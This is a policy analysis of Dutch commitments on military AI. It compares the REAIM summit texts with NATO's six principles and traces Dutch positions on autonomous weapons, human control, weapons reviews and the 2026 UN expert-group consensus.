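# REAIM, NATO's principles for military AI and the Dutch Ministry of Defence's own AI policy

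## The three sets of commitments and who is responsible for them

The Netherlands works under three sets of commitments on the military use of artificial intelligence (AI). The first comes from REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), a series of international summits that the Dutch government began in The Hague in February 2023. The second is NATO's six Principles of Responsible Use, which its members adopted in October 2021. The third is national policy, which consists of the Ministry of Defence's Data Science and AI Strategy 2023-2027 (the Defence AI strategy) and a separate cabinet position on autonomous weapons.

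None of these texts is a treaty, but international humanitarian law does legally bind the Netherlands. It limits how parties to an armed conflict may fight and protects people who take no part in the fighting. The commitments are additional promises about how a state will develop, test and use AI while obeying that law.

Two forms of military AI cause most of the argument. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. A decision-support system analyses data and offers options to a person, who then decides. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes decision-support systems that recommend courses of action to combat commanders. It lists them alongside targeting systems such as Maven, which US forces used to help identify targets in Iran between February and April 2026.

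### How a motion on new weapons became a summit on AI

REAIM goes back to a motion in the Dutch House of Representatives that did not mention AI. In *Motie van het lid Koopmans c.s* (April 2019), Koopmans, Van Helvert and colleagues warned that new technology was producing weapons that are cheap, easy to make and able to kill on an enormous scale, and that existing non-proliferation treaties did not cover them. They called on the government to press, with like-minded countries and in a "practical and realistic" way, for a treaty or other binding international rules on these potential weapons of mass destruction. The House uses a motion to tell the cabinet what it wants. This creates no legal duty, but ministers have to account for what they do with the motion.

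The cabinet responded by announcing a conference in a letter of 20 September 2019, as the Dutch government noted in reply to parliamentary questions. It planned to hold the conference within a year, but the event did not take place until 2023. By October 2021 the Dutch government (2021) had chosen military AI as the subject, because AI was among the most disruptive technologies and had many military uses. The stated aim was now a concrete step towards international agreements on "normative frameworks", based on existing international law. The government added another motive after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Writing in July 2022 about preparations for the conference, it stressed the need to keep investing in armed forces that could defend the country.

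Both motives appear in the Dutch government's *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2023), a letter to parliament of 26 January, three weeks before the summit. The foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, and the defence minister, Kajsa Ollongren, wrote that they wanted to show why armed forces need AI and what it can do. They also wanted to start work on widely shared frameworks and on safeguards for humanitarian law. They named unpredictable systems, a lack of human control and the escalation of violence as risks. Because civilian companies develop most AI, the ministers invited industry, universities and campaign groups as well as governments.

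About 2,000 people from more than 100 countries attended the summit, including 80 government delegations. The ministers reported the results in a second letter, the Dutch government's *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2023) of 23 June. More than 50 countries, including the United States and China, had endorsed a Call to Action. South Korea, the co-host, would organise the next summit. The ministers also announced an independent Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM) to advise on frameworks and regulation, and promised to pay for regional training of government officials. They wrote that the government had carried out the Koopmans motion by holding REAIM.

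That is a generous reading. The House had asked for binding rules on weapons of mass destruction and received a non-binding declaration on military AI in general, from logistics to drone swarms. In an internal memo asking Hoekstra to approve the June letter, *Resultaten REAIM en afronding Motie Koopmans* (2023), officials at the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs argued that binding agreements on military AI make sense only if enough countries support them. This is a serious argument, and the word "realistic" in the motion gives it some support. It explains why the cabinet started with dialogue, but it does not show that the dialogue completed what the House had asked for, and the same memo calls the Call to Action a first step.

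The ministers also ruled out REAIM becoming a rival forum for negotiations or decisions on autonomous weapons, which a Group of Governmental Experts already discussed under a UN weapons convention. REAIM's scope was wider and included data analysis, decision support and reconnaissance.

Three summits have taken place so far. At the third, 35 of 80 states signed the recommendations, Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported.

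| Date | Place | Host | Outcome text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-16 February 2023 | The Hague | Netherlands, with South Korea | Call to Action |
| 9-10 September 2024 | Seoul | South Korea, with the Netherlands | Blueprint for Action |
| 4-5 February 2026 | A Coruña | Spain, with support from both earlier hosts | Pathways to Action |

All three outcome texts are non-binding. States decide at each summit whether to endorse the new text, so the group of endorsing states changes from summit to summit.

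### Two ministries

Foreign Affairs and Defence share the work on REAIM, though not evenly. According to the Dutch government's *About REAIM 2023*, Hoekstra hosted the first summit "in close cooperation with the Ministry of Defence". His officials handled the draft of the letter that both ministers signed afterwards, and the foreign minister launched GC REAIM. In January 2023 the two ministers said their joint task was to put the risks of AI on the international agenda and promote its responsible development and use. They did not say which ministry would do what. In practice, Foreign Affairs has done most of the diplomacy, while Defence has to work with the results because it buys and deploys the systems.

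Their comments at the close of the summit, which the Dutch government published together, show their different outlooks. Hoekstra promised that the Netherlands would remain a driving force behind international agreements. Ollongren spoke about simpler operations, faster decisions and fewer casualties, and said Defence would keep working on responsible use with EU and NATO partners.

### What the NATO principles commit the Netherlands to

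NATO's defence ministers adopted the alliance's first AI strategy in October 2021, sixteen months before the REAIM summit in The Hague. It centres on six principles: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. In 2022 NATO set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to help members apply them. The allies revised the strategy in July 2024 and kept the principles. NATO has published only summaries of both versions.

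NATO's principles are a political commitment, meaning a promise between governments that is not law. No parliament ratified them, and an ally that ignores them breaks no treaty and faces no court. The promise still has some force. NATO decides by consensus, so the Dutch government agreed to the text itself and cannot easily say that it does not apply to Dutch systems. Allies can raise a lapse in NATO's committees, and members of the Dutch parliament can ask the defence minister to explain it. Each member has to work out for itself how to turn a word like "governability" into a contract clause, a test or an order.

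The NATO principles commit the Netherlands more firmly than the REAIM texts do, because they cover a fixed group of states with shared planning and a permanent organisation. However, they don't apply to China or Russia, while REAIM's purpose was to involve a wider group of states.

### The Dutch texts

The Defence AI strategy is the ministry's own internal policy, which a minister can change without passing a law. It sets direction for the ministry's data, technology, staff and working methods. Ollongren and her state secretary, Christophe van der Maat, sent it to parliament on 8 June 2023 with a covering letter, the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Brief van de minister en staatssecretaris van Defensie* (2023). No one from Foreign Affairs signed the letter. In it, the two promised that Defence would always develop and use AI within existing law, including humanitarian law. They gave REAIM as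 an example of the international work on rules and standards that they wanted to support.

Two weeks later, the June letter on REAIM referred in turn to the Defence AI strategy. The Call to Action includes an appeal to states to write national strategies for military AI, and Hoekstra and Ollongren noted that the Netherlands already had this one. They said they would encourage other countries to write their own. The government has little ground to object when others compare the strategy with the REAIM texts, because it presented the strategy abroad as an example.

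The policy on autonomous weapons has a different origin and different owners. In December 2021 two advisory bodies, one on international affairs and one on international law, published joint advice, and the cabinet responded with its position in 2022. Hoekstra and Ollongren jointly restated that position in June 2023, which is that autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international law should be banned internationally and the rest regulated. As a cabinet position, it guides what Dutch diplomats and the armed forces do, but it is not a statute. The matter is still open internationally. States ended their UN talks in November 2026 with a plan to develop regulations by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

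### The resolutions at the United Nations

To involve governments that choose not to attend summits, the Netherlands and South Korea took military AI to the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote. On 24 December 2024 the Assembly adopted their resolution 79/239, its first on the subject. *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024) affirms in its opening paragraph that international law "applies to matters governed by it" throughout the life cycle of military AI. Dutch ministers later told parliament that the resolution confirms that international law applies to the full life cycle, which goes slightly further than the text. States can accept the actual wording and still disagree about which stages, such as research or procurement, the law governs.

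The Assembly also asked the secretary-general to collect the views of states and others. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin note in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that his report, published in June 2025, was the first by a secretary-general on AI in the military domain.

The follow-up, resolution 80/58, passed on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, the United Nations reported. The United States had voted for the first resolution. It voted against this one, together with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, because it saw the text as a first step towards global governance of the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. This was awkward for the Netherlands because its most important ally was now voting against a Dutch initiative that China had not opposed.

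General Assembly resolutions are recommendations and do not bind states, but the Assembly can decide what the UN itself will do. In resolution 80/58 it decided to hold three days of "informal exchanges" in Geneva. The operative paragraphs, quoted on the website of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), opened the meeting to all states, the Red Cross, academics, campaign groups and industry. UNODA was to write a factual summary for the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament.

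The exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. Participants discussed proposals ranging from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary pledges and information exchange, but Klare reports that they reached no consensus on any of them. Russia opposed every binding measure and the United States stayed away. Most participants did agree that more consultations would be useful. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, see the exchanges as a possible start for a single, more permanent UN forum, but they expect the number of existing initiatives and the reluctance of the great powers to make that difficult.

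On 30 October 2026 the First Committee adopted a third Dutch-Korean resolution, with 171 states in favour. *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that the resolution includes a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use of AI. The Netherlands has broad support for talking about norms, but it has not yet obtained any new rule on military AI through this route.

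### A second motion, and the cabinet's answer

The House had by then lowered its demands. On 4 December 2024, during the debate on the 2025 defence budget, Van Dijk, Van der Wal and colleagues (2024) asked the government in *Motie van het lid Olger van Dijk c.s* to keep a leading role in the international dialogue on military AI, to arrive at international norms "if possible", and to report back in 2025. Koopmans and his co-signatories had wanted a treaty or other binding rules. Van Dijk's motion, which the House adopted, left open what form the norms should take.

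The Dutch government answered on 15 December 2025 in the *Brief van de ministers van Defensie en van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025), signed by Ruben Brekelmans (Defence) and David van Weel (Foreign Affairs). On the country's leading role, the ministers reported that the Netherlands had co-hosted the Seoul summit, where 61 countries supported the Blueprint, had taken two resolutions through the General Assembly, and was chairing the expert group on autonomous weapons. Prime Minister Dick Schoof had also presented the GC REAIM report to the Assembly in September.

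The ministers were more cautious about norms. They described the Blueprint as non-binding and wrote that diverging geopolitical interests limited the prospects for international norms, while the speed of the technology and its mix of civilian and military uses made regulation harder. They also said that the Netherlands must not fall behind in the competition for AI capabilities, given what the United States and China were spending. For 2026, they planned to take "ambitious but achievable" steps with partners and expected the Geneva meetings to determine the direction of further work. Six months later, the participants in those meetings agreed to continue meeting.

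The ministers mentioned a US-led political declaration on military AI and a US defence partnership, but not NATO or its six principles. Hoekstra and Ollongren did not refer to NATO in their two REAIM letters of 2023 either. Parliament has thus received regular accounts of the texts the Netherlands promotes abroad, but these accounts do not explain how those texts relate to what the country had already promised its allies. The Dutch government's *De Nederlandse Internationale AI-Strategie*, from 2026, briefly makes the link. It states that the cabinet will continue its work through REAIM and the UN, in coordination with the EU and NATO "where relevant".

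The ministers responsible for these commitments changed when a new government under Rob Jetten took office on 23 February 2026, less than three weeks after the summit in A Coruña. Tom Berendsen succeeded Van Weel at Foreign Affairs, according to the Dutch government's *New minister of foreign affairs and minister of foreign trade* (2026). Dilan Yeşilgöz-Zegerius is now minister of defence, according to the Dutch government's *Members of the government*. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, one of the eight members who signed the Koopmans motion in 2019, is minister for foreign trade and development in the same cabinet.

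## How the REAIM texts compare with NATO's six principles

The REAIM texts and NATO's principles share much of their content, but the allies used firmer verbs. In the 2021 strategy, NATO and its members "commit to ensuring" that the AI applications they develop or consider deploying will meet all six principles. States that endorse a REAIM text mostly recognise, acknowledge or invite. REAIM's Call to Action (2023) invites governments, companies and researchers to support a series of statements. One paragraph of its Blueprint for Action, *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), resembles NATO's list and gives six points that endorsers "acknowledge". Five of the 21 recommendations in REAIM's Pathways to Action (2026), in paragraphs 8 to 12, deal with law and general principles.

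| Principle | NATO | Call to Action | Blueprint | Pathways, paragraphs 8-12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Develop and use AI under national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law | Use AI "in full accordance with international legal obligations" | Apply AI under national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law | Comply with international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, "as required throughout the life cycles" |
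| Responsibility and accountability | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care"; clear human responsibility | Humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions | Responsibility "can never be transferred to machines" | States and individuals remain accountable for actions and omissions |
| Explainability and traceability | "Appropriately understandable and transparent" applications, with review and validation | Personnel should sufficiently understand the systems they use | Personnel should be able to understand, explain and trace outputs | A challenge that better assurance methods can address |
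| Reliability | "Explicit, well-defined use cases", with testing inside them over the whole life cycle | A warning about adoption without enough testing | Safeguards against malfunctions | A challenge that better assurance methods can address |
| Governability | Ability to detect unintended consequences and to step in, for example by deactivating a system | "Appropriate safeguards and human oversight" | "Appropriate human involvement", including judgement and control over the use of force | Decision-support systems should not replace human judgement |
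| Bias mitigation | "Proactive steps" to minimise unintended bias | Personnel should understand possible biases in data | Safeguards against the effects of biased data and algorithms | A challenge that better assurance methods can address |

### Where the wording differs

The REAIM and NATO texts are close on lawfulness. The Call to Action does not name humanitarian law or human rights law, but the two later REAIM texts name both. The words "as required" in the Pathways leave states the same room to disagree as the 2024 UN resolution does.

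REAIM is more demanding than NATO on accountability. NATO's principle calls for clear human responsibility without specifying whose. Under paragraph 10 of the Pathways, both states and individuals are accountable for their decisions, actions and omissions throughout the life cycle. An official who skipped a necessary test could therefore be accountable along with the commander who later used the system.

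NATO's explainability principle requires AI applications to be understandable and open to review. The Blueprint focuses on the people who receive an application's output. That is arguably the better test, since engineers can document a system thoroughly and still leave its operator confused. Neither standard is easy to meet. In *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*, Nguyen (2024), a NATO adviser, listed AI being "still a black box" among the alliance's main challenges.

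NATO's text is more precise on reliability. It ties testing to a defined use, so results from one task do not automatically qualify a system for another. Paragraph 11 of the Pathways only describes reliability as a challenge, but the document's later recommendations for national policy also link testing to defined use cases.

The widest gap is on governability. NATO requires "the ability to take steps, such as disengagement or deactivation" when a system shows unintended behaviour. Deactivation is only an example, but some means of intervening is mandatory. None of the three REAIM texts mentions disengaging or deactivating a system. The Pathways lists "loss of control" as a risk, and its "responsible by design" approach runs from planning to decommissioning, but decommissioning means retiring a system, not stopping one that behaves in unintended ways.

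REAIM's texts rely instead on human involvement, a different safeguard. A person may approve every step but have no way to halt a system once it is running, and an off switch is of little use if nobody is watching. The omission is less serious for decision-support systems, the subject of paragraph 12, because the user can ignore the advice. It matters more for autonomous weapons, and REAIM's founders left negotiations on those to the UN expert group.

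NATO also promises more on bias; its strategy specifically mentions bias related to gender, ethnicity and personal attributes. The Blueprint comes fairly close, because it treats safeguards against the effects of bias as necessary. The Pathways is weaker than both, but its endorsers describe it as a step towards putting the principles of the two earlier texts into practice, so its softer wording does not cancel what states accepted in Seoul. A state that endorses only the Pathways, though, promises less on bias than a NATO member does.

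### What each side adds

REAIM deals with relations between rivals, which NATO's principles leave out. The Blueprint warns of arms races, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict. It calls for human control over decisions on nuclear weapons and for keeping AI from contributing to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The call on weapons of mass destruction is the closest REAIM has come to the subject of the Koopmans motion, but neither call appears in the Pathways.

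The Pathways proposes voluntary confidence-building measures, which are steps to reduce mistrust between states. Governments could share their policies and methods for weapons reviews, hold joint exercises, visit each other's facilities and set up crisis communications. The text also recommends helping developing countries through regional centres and technology cooperation. Without this help, they may lack the staff and laboratories to follow any of the principles.

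NATO adds speed and interoperability, the ability of different allies' systems to work together. The allies intended the principles partly as a common baseline for interoperability. In its revised 2024 strategy, NATO called it "vital" to use new AI technologies, where applicable, "as soon as possible". REAIM's Call to Action also accepts that slow adoption can cause a military disadvantage, but warns that premature adoption can cause harm.

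### No formal link

None of the three REAIM texts names NATO or its principles. The Call to Action recognises existing "AI principles and international initiatives" in general terms. The Pathways refers to UN resolutions, the UN expert group and the GC REAIM report. When NATO revised its strategy seventeen months after the summit in The Hague, it did not mention REAIM. It cited a "landmark" UN resolution on AI, but this cannot have been the Dutch-Korean one, which the General Assembly adopted five months after NATO's revision. In its 2022 plan for autonomous systems, however, NATO promised to align with guiding principles that states had endorsed under the UN weapons convention.

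The REAIM texts give no reason for not mentioning NATO. The most likely reason is that REAIM's organisers wanted states outside the alliance to sign, and a reference to NATO would have made that harder for some of them, especially China. REAIM also addresses companies and universities, which have no part in NATO's commitments. The division of work between the two Dutch ministries may have contributed to the omission.

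The Blueprint does name the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a separate American initiative. At the close of the first summit, Hoekstra (2023), in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*, thanked the United States for its work on "norms and principles" and promised full Dutch support. The organisers apparently found it easier to mention one state's diplomatic initiative than a military alliance's rules. Leaving NATO out did not keep China's support, however. China endorsed the Call to Action but not the Blueprint, as Lee reported from Seoul in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*.

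In May 2026, Dutch defence minister Yeşilgöz-Zegerius discussed both NATO's principles and REAIM in a reply to two members of parliament. They had asked whether the Netherlands should set its own standards for military AI instead of leaving them to foreign powers. In her reply, which appears in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Jagtenberg en El Boujdaini* (2026), she cited international law and added that the Netherlands endorses the NATO principles. She said new agreements need the participation of the states that develop the most advanced AI. The Netherlands was pursuing those agreements through REAIM and the UN expert group. She treated NATO's principles as settled and REAIM as the place to seek wider agreement, but did not present either as the basis for the other.

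### How NATO's principles are meant to reach a member

The Review Board is NATO's main instrument for turning the principles into practice. Each ally nominates one member, from government, a university, a company or a civil society group. According to NATO's (2022) summary of the board's mandate, it produces toolkits and a certification standard, and allies use it to exchange experience. NATO's own bodies must comply with the standard once the board issues it, and the managers of their AI projects must periodically assess whether they are following the principles. All of this is voluntary for the allies, so the Dutch Ministry of Defence does not have to use the board's tools, although it has promised to follow the principles. The summary lists no power to inspect national systems.

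The certification standard was to be the board's most important product. The board began work on it on 7 February 2023, a week before the summit in The Hague, to translate the principles into "concrete checks and balances". NATO (2023) expected the board to finish by the end of that year. The timeline on NATO's *Innovation and technology* page, updated on 30 November 2026, includes the start of this work but no release, so NATO has either not completed the standard or not announced it there.

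In autumn 2024 Matthew Johnson, then head of responsible AI at the Pentagon, told Breaking Defense that his team and NATO had jointly developed a version of the American toolkit that matched NATO's principles (*Pentagon developing 'Responsible AI' guides for defense, intelligence, interagency*). The toolkit is an interactive checklist for people who manage AI projects. Johnson said that if allies' checks are similar enough, one country may be able to accept another's certificate without repeating the work. He also said that the NATO version was not public, so outsiders cannot judge how strict it is or whether the Netherlands uses it.

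Testing has made more visible progress. NATO's innovation accelerator, DIANA, has had a network of 182 test centres in 28 allied countries since March 2024. In June 2025 the Netherlands and five other allies signed a letter of intent for a network of "Innovation Ranges", where armed forces can try out new technology. The Latvian range started its first testing and validation campaign for uncrewed systems in March 2026. NATO wants allied facilities to be able to determine whether an AI application complies with the principles, but without a published standard it is unclear what a system would have to do to pass.

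Defence planning, through which NATO agrees with each ally what forces and equipment it should provide, could put more pressure on governments. The 2024 strategy calls for "measurable steps" in this process, but these concern integrating AI into allied forces, not complying with the principles. A plan that NATO leaders endorsed in The Hague in 2025 sets a maximum of 24 months for bringing new technological products into service, but allies have no deadline for showing that they use the technology responsibly. The Review Board has instructions not to raise "unnecessary barriers to adopting AI at the speed of relevance".

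### NATO's purchase of Maven

NATO's own purchases show how the principles work where the alliance has direct control. On 25 March 2025 its communications agency, the NCIA, completed the purchase of Maven Smart System NATO from the American company Palantir. It is a version of the system that US forces later used in Iran. The software combines intelligence and supports targeting, planning and decision-making, partly with large language models. NATO's Joint Warfare Centre (2025) called it the alliance's "first AI-enabled warfighting command and control system". Rozouvan reports in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* that the allies agreed to buy it without competing bids.

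The purchase took six months from the statement of requirements, and NATO's operational command expected to start using the system within 30 days of the announcement. In that announcement, *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), NCIA promised that commanders could use AI "safely and securely" but did not mention the six principles, the Review Board or any assessment.

In its 2021 strategy, NATO said it would carry out "appropriate risk and/or impact assessments" before deploying AI. No such assessment of Maven appears to be public. NATO may well have made one, since the strategy does not require publication and an assessment of a targeting system would contain secrets. But NATO could have published a short summary of which uses it had tested and how a commander can override or switch off the system. Without one, neither parliaments nor the public can tell whether the principles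 affected the purchase.

Janes reported that NATO had also installed the system at its command in Brunssum, in the southern Netherlands, and quoted Vice Admiral Morley as saying, "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us."

### Who has endorsed the REAIM texts

Counts of the states supporting the Call to Action vary. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* gives 57, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, while Hoekstra spoke of more than 60. The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 61 for the Blueprint. According to HCSS (2026), the Hague research centre that acts as GC REAIM's secretariat, 35 states initially supported the Pathways, and more than 40 did by the end of February 2026. The undated official list, the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration*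 (2026), has 45 names.

| Text | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action (2023) | 57 to more than 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Blueprint for Action (2024) | 61 | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action (2026) | 45 | No | No |

The Spanish list includes 24 of NATO's 32 members. The missing allies are Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Poland, Slovakia and the United States. Four of them border Russia, but so do Finland and Norway, which endorsed the text. A government missing from the list may still support responsible use. Latvia, for example, hosts one of NATO's new testing ranges.

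REAIM seems to extend NATO's standards to the rest of the world only in part. Twenty-one states outside the alliance have endorsed its text, including Japan, Kenya, Pakistan and Switzerland, but that text lacks NATO's requirement to step in when a system behaves in unintended ways, and its passage on bias is weaker. A quarter of the allies have not endorsed it, though they remain committed to the NATO principles.

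The American absence matters most. *Europeanising NATO* (International Centre for Defence and Security, 2026) describes the United States as dominant in the military use of AI and in the AI industry, while adoption among European allies is uneven. European governments are buying American systems as they catch up. Poland signed a contract for Maven in November 2026 (Adamowski, *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*, 2026). Poland's commitment to the NATO principles covers its use of Maven, but neither Poland nor the United States has endorsed the Pathways.

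## Human control over weapons in Dutch policy

A person still takes the final decision when using a system such as Maven, but people have to exercise control over an autonomous weapon earlier, when they design it, set its limits and activate it. Dutch policy on these weapons is older than REAIM. It began with advice from the Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV) and the Advisory Committee on Issues of Public International Law (CAVV), which argued in 2015 that people must keep "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons. They updated that advice in 2021 with ten recommendations.

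### The 2021 advice and the cabinet's response

The advisers wanted an explicit ban on fully autonomous weapons but would allow partially autonomous ones as long as people kept meaningful control. They thought the Netherlands needed partially autonomous weapons because these are generally faster, safer and more precise, and because people react too slowly to stop a hypersonic missile. But they also expected such weapons to lower the threshold for using force and warned that some states and armed groups would misuse them.

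The Dutch government responded on 17 June 2022. For years it had sided with countries that wanted to clarify existing law but would not commit to a ban. Hoekstra and Ollongren now accepted "in full" the recommendation to seek one. But because states had never agreed on what separates full from partial autonomy, the ministers based their distinction instead on whether a weapon can be developed and used in line with international law. They also wanted Defence to remain free to study fully autonomous weapons that an opponent might use, even unlawful ones.

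The ministers were more hesitant about liability. The advisers had suggested considering strict liability, under which a state would be liable for harm done by its autonomous weapons without proof of fault. The ministers replied that current international law contains no such rule and promised to look into it.

### Which weapons the ban would cover

The Dutch Ministry of Defence's AI strategy, *Defensie Strategie Data Science en AI 2023-2027*, repeats this division between an international ban on autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully and further regulation of other weapons with autonomous features.

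Two existing systems are clearly permitted. Patriot is a ground-based missile system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, and Goalkeeper is a rapid-fire gun that protects ships at close range. In the strategy, the ministry describes both as defensive systems that can recognise, identify and track targets autonomously, and expects them to become more important. The cabinet had already warned in 2022 that too broad a definition could put them under the ban, while too narrow a definition would leave the ban with little effect.

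Neither document names a prohibited weapon, but the legal test gives some indication of what would be prohibited. Humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, take precautions and avoid civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. A weapon that left nobody able to make those judgements would fail the test.

Using a weapon that the Dutch formula would ban is already illegal. The advisers acknowledged this, since they saw the task mainly as making existing rules concrete. A ban could still help manufacturers and commanders if it specified which designs it covers, but the Dutch formula does not. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a more specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects are unpredictable. Patriot and Goalkeeper could fall outside the first of these categories when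 they fire at missiles, so the Netherlands could adopt a more specific ban without giving up the systems it wants to protect.

### From "meaningful" to "context-appropriate" control

| Date | Source | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 and 2021 | AIV and CAVV | "Meaningful human control" |
| October 2021 | NATO principles | "Appropriate human-machine interaction" |
| June 2022 | Cabinet response | Human judgement, with a degree of control that differs by situation |
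| June 2023 | Defence AI strategy | "Meaningful human control", as a question to work out |
| April 2025 | Dutch submission to the UN | "Context-appropriate human judgment and control" |
| February 2026 | Brekelmans in A Coruña | "Proper human agency and control" |

The change began in 2022, when the cabinet accepted meaningful human control as the starting point for regulation but declined to define it. It agreed with the advisers that the purpose of control is to preserve human judgement, because humanitarian law places its duties on the people who plan, order or carry out an attack. It also called the advisers' criteria for exercising control a good basis for regulation. These included the type of target, how long and over what area the weapon operates, and how well people and machine work together.

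The Dutch government submitted its *National contribution to SG report*, which covers military AI as a whole, to the UN secretary-general in April 2025. Under the heading "More human control does not ensure more responsible AI", the government argued that no single method suits every system and that states must set the degree of control case by case.

The government had also changed the list of relevant factors. It kept the operational context and the interaction between people and machines, but added the effect on a system's "ability to operate autonomously in hostile environments". The 2022 criteria all help to limit a weapon, whereas a state could use the new factor to justify less human control if more would make the weapon less effective. For example, a drone that needs an operator's approval by radio is useless once the enemy jams the signal.

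The submission covered a broad subject, so the government may not have had weapons in mind here. But ThePrint reported in March 2026 that the phrase "context appropriate human judgment and control" also appeared in the draft rules on autonomous weapons that Dutch diplomats were steering through the UN expert group.

### Are these positions consistent?

Brekelmans (2026) sounded stricter in *Toespraak minister Brekelmans bij Roundtable REAIM*. He told the summit in A Coruña that leaving life-or-death decisions to machines "without proper human agency and control" was unacceptable. He also said that regulation must be practical.

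The speech and the UN submission are compatible. Brekelmans insisted on a minimum of human control, and the submission concerns how much control a particular system needs. Human control can be necessary for responsible use without guaranteeing it. For example, an operator who has two seconds to approve each target is formally in control but can check very little.

Nobody has defined the minimum level of human control, so "proper" and "context-appropriate" can both mean whatever a ministry considers sufficient. Brekelmans opened his speech with Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack of June 2025 in which 117 drones struck Russian bombers. By his account, the drones navigated autonomously and identified their own targets. He presented this as the reality of AI in warfare but did not say how much control the Ukrainians had kept, or whether it was enough.

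NATO's wording requires less human involvement, since an operator who only watches a screen is also interacting with a machine. The alliance partly compensates by requiring a way to intervene when a system behaves in unintended ways. Dutch policy is therefore compatible with NATO's principle but requires more human judgement.

A flexible standard makes sense because combat situations differ. The cabinet compared a ship defending itself against a missile on the open sea with a chaotic fight in a densely populated area. The ship could sink if a person had to approve every shot, but a rule loose enough for the ship would endanger civilians in the second case. A fixed definition might also become outdated as the technology changes.

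The main argument against a case-by-case standard is that outsiders cannot check whether a state complies. At a UN meeting in September 2026, Russia said that states should choose the forms and methods of control themselves, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A case-by-case standard without further criteria leads to much the same result, although Russia opposes any new restrictions and the Netherlands does not. At the same meeting, Austria warned that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine international law.

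The government could make a standard that varies with the situation easier to check by applying the criteria it praised in 2022 to each weapon and publishing the limits it sets on targets, time and area. EU rules already include a firmer test for the European Defence Fund, which finances joint military research and does not support lethal autonomous weapons that rule out meaningful human control over decisions to attack people.

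### The weapons review

Such a check can take place during the legal review that the Netherlands already conducts for new weapons. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. In the Netherlands, the Advisory Committee on International Law and Conventional Weapons Use (AIRCW) assesses new weapons and methods of warfare. The defence minister then decides whether the armed forces may use them.

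The committee publishes its advice online but leaves out commercially confidential and operational information. Publication matters because the minister who approves a weapon also heads the ministry that wants to buy it. The AIV and CAVV had wanted the Netherlands to press for compulsory publication of review results in all countries. The government rejected full disclosure, citing state security and commercial secrets, though it encourages other states to share results where they can. The government also promised to explore giving the AIRCW a basis in Dutch law.

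Software makes the review harder because an update can change how a weapon recognises targets long after the minister has approved it. Retraining an AI model on new data can do this without any change to the hardware. The cabinet's 2022 response does not cover this situation. Article 36 applies to new weapons, so whether a modified weapon needs another review depends on whether it counts as new. A clearer display for the operator would hardly make a weapon new, but an update that let it engage a new class of target arguably would, because the earlier legal advice would have assessed a different use.

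Other Dutch commitments would make a second review easier, although they do not require one. The cabinet said that the models and data behind partially autonomous weapons must be traceable and explainable at all times, and that auditors should be able to test algorithms against standards. A committee with access to those models and data could compare the modified system with the one it originally assessed.

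States have not agreed on this internationally either. Ireland told the September meeting that the Dutch chair's draft of June 2026 had recognised the need for legal reviews after modification, but that the final text left this out. France wanted experts to return to the subject. The United States said the group needed more time to work out when and how states should review modified systems.

### The consensus text of September 2026

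The draft came from the UN expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the group from 2024 to 2026. States had asked it to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group could therefore write possible rules while leaving open whether they would become binding.

In den Bosch introduced a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it during 30 days of formal meetings across three years. In September 2025, 42 countries declared it a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

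The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. States agreed for the first time on a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems. They also agreed that users need control and human judgement to comply with the law, and listed measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable. The Netherlands welcomed the result as a significant breakthrough, according to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026). That assessment seems fair, given that Russia, China, the United States and Israel all accepted the report.

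Consensus required major concessions, though. Brazil complained that the group had weakened the prohibitions and removed references to reliability, predictability and traceability that had been in every earlier version. Norway regretted the absence of a requirement that a person authorise major changes to a weapon's mission or targets. Austria blamed a few delegations that had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. In den Bosch had anticipated such disappointment when he presented the report, saying that consensus requires accommodation and that the concessions were neither a loss nor the end of the work.

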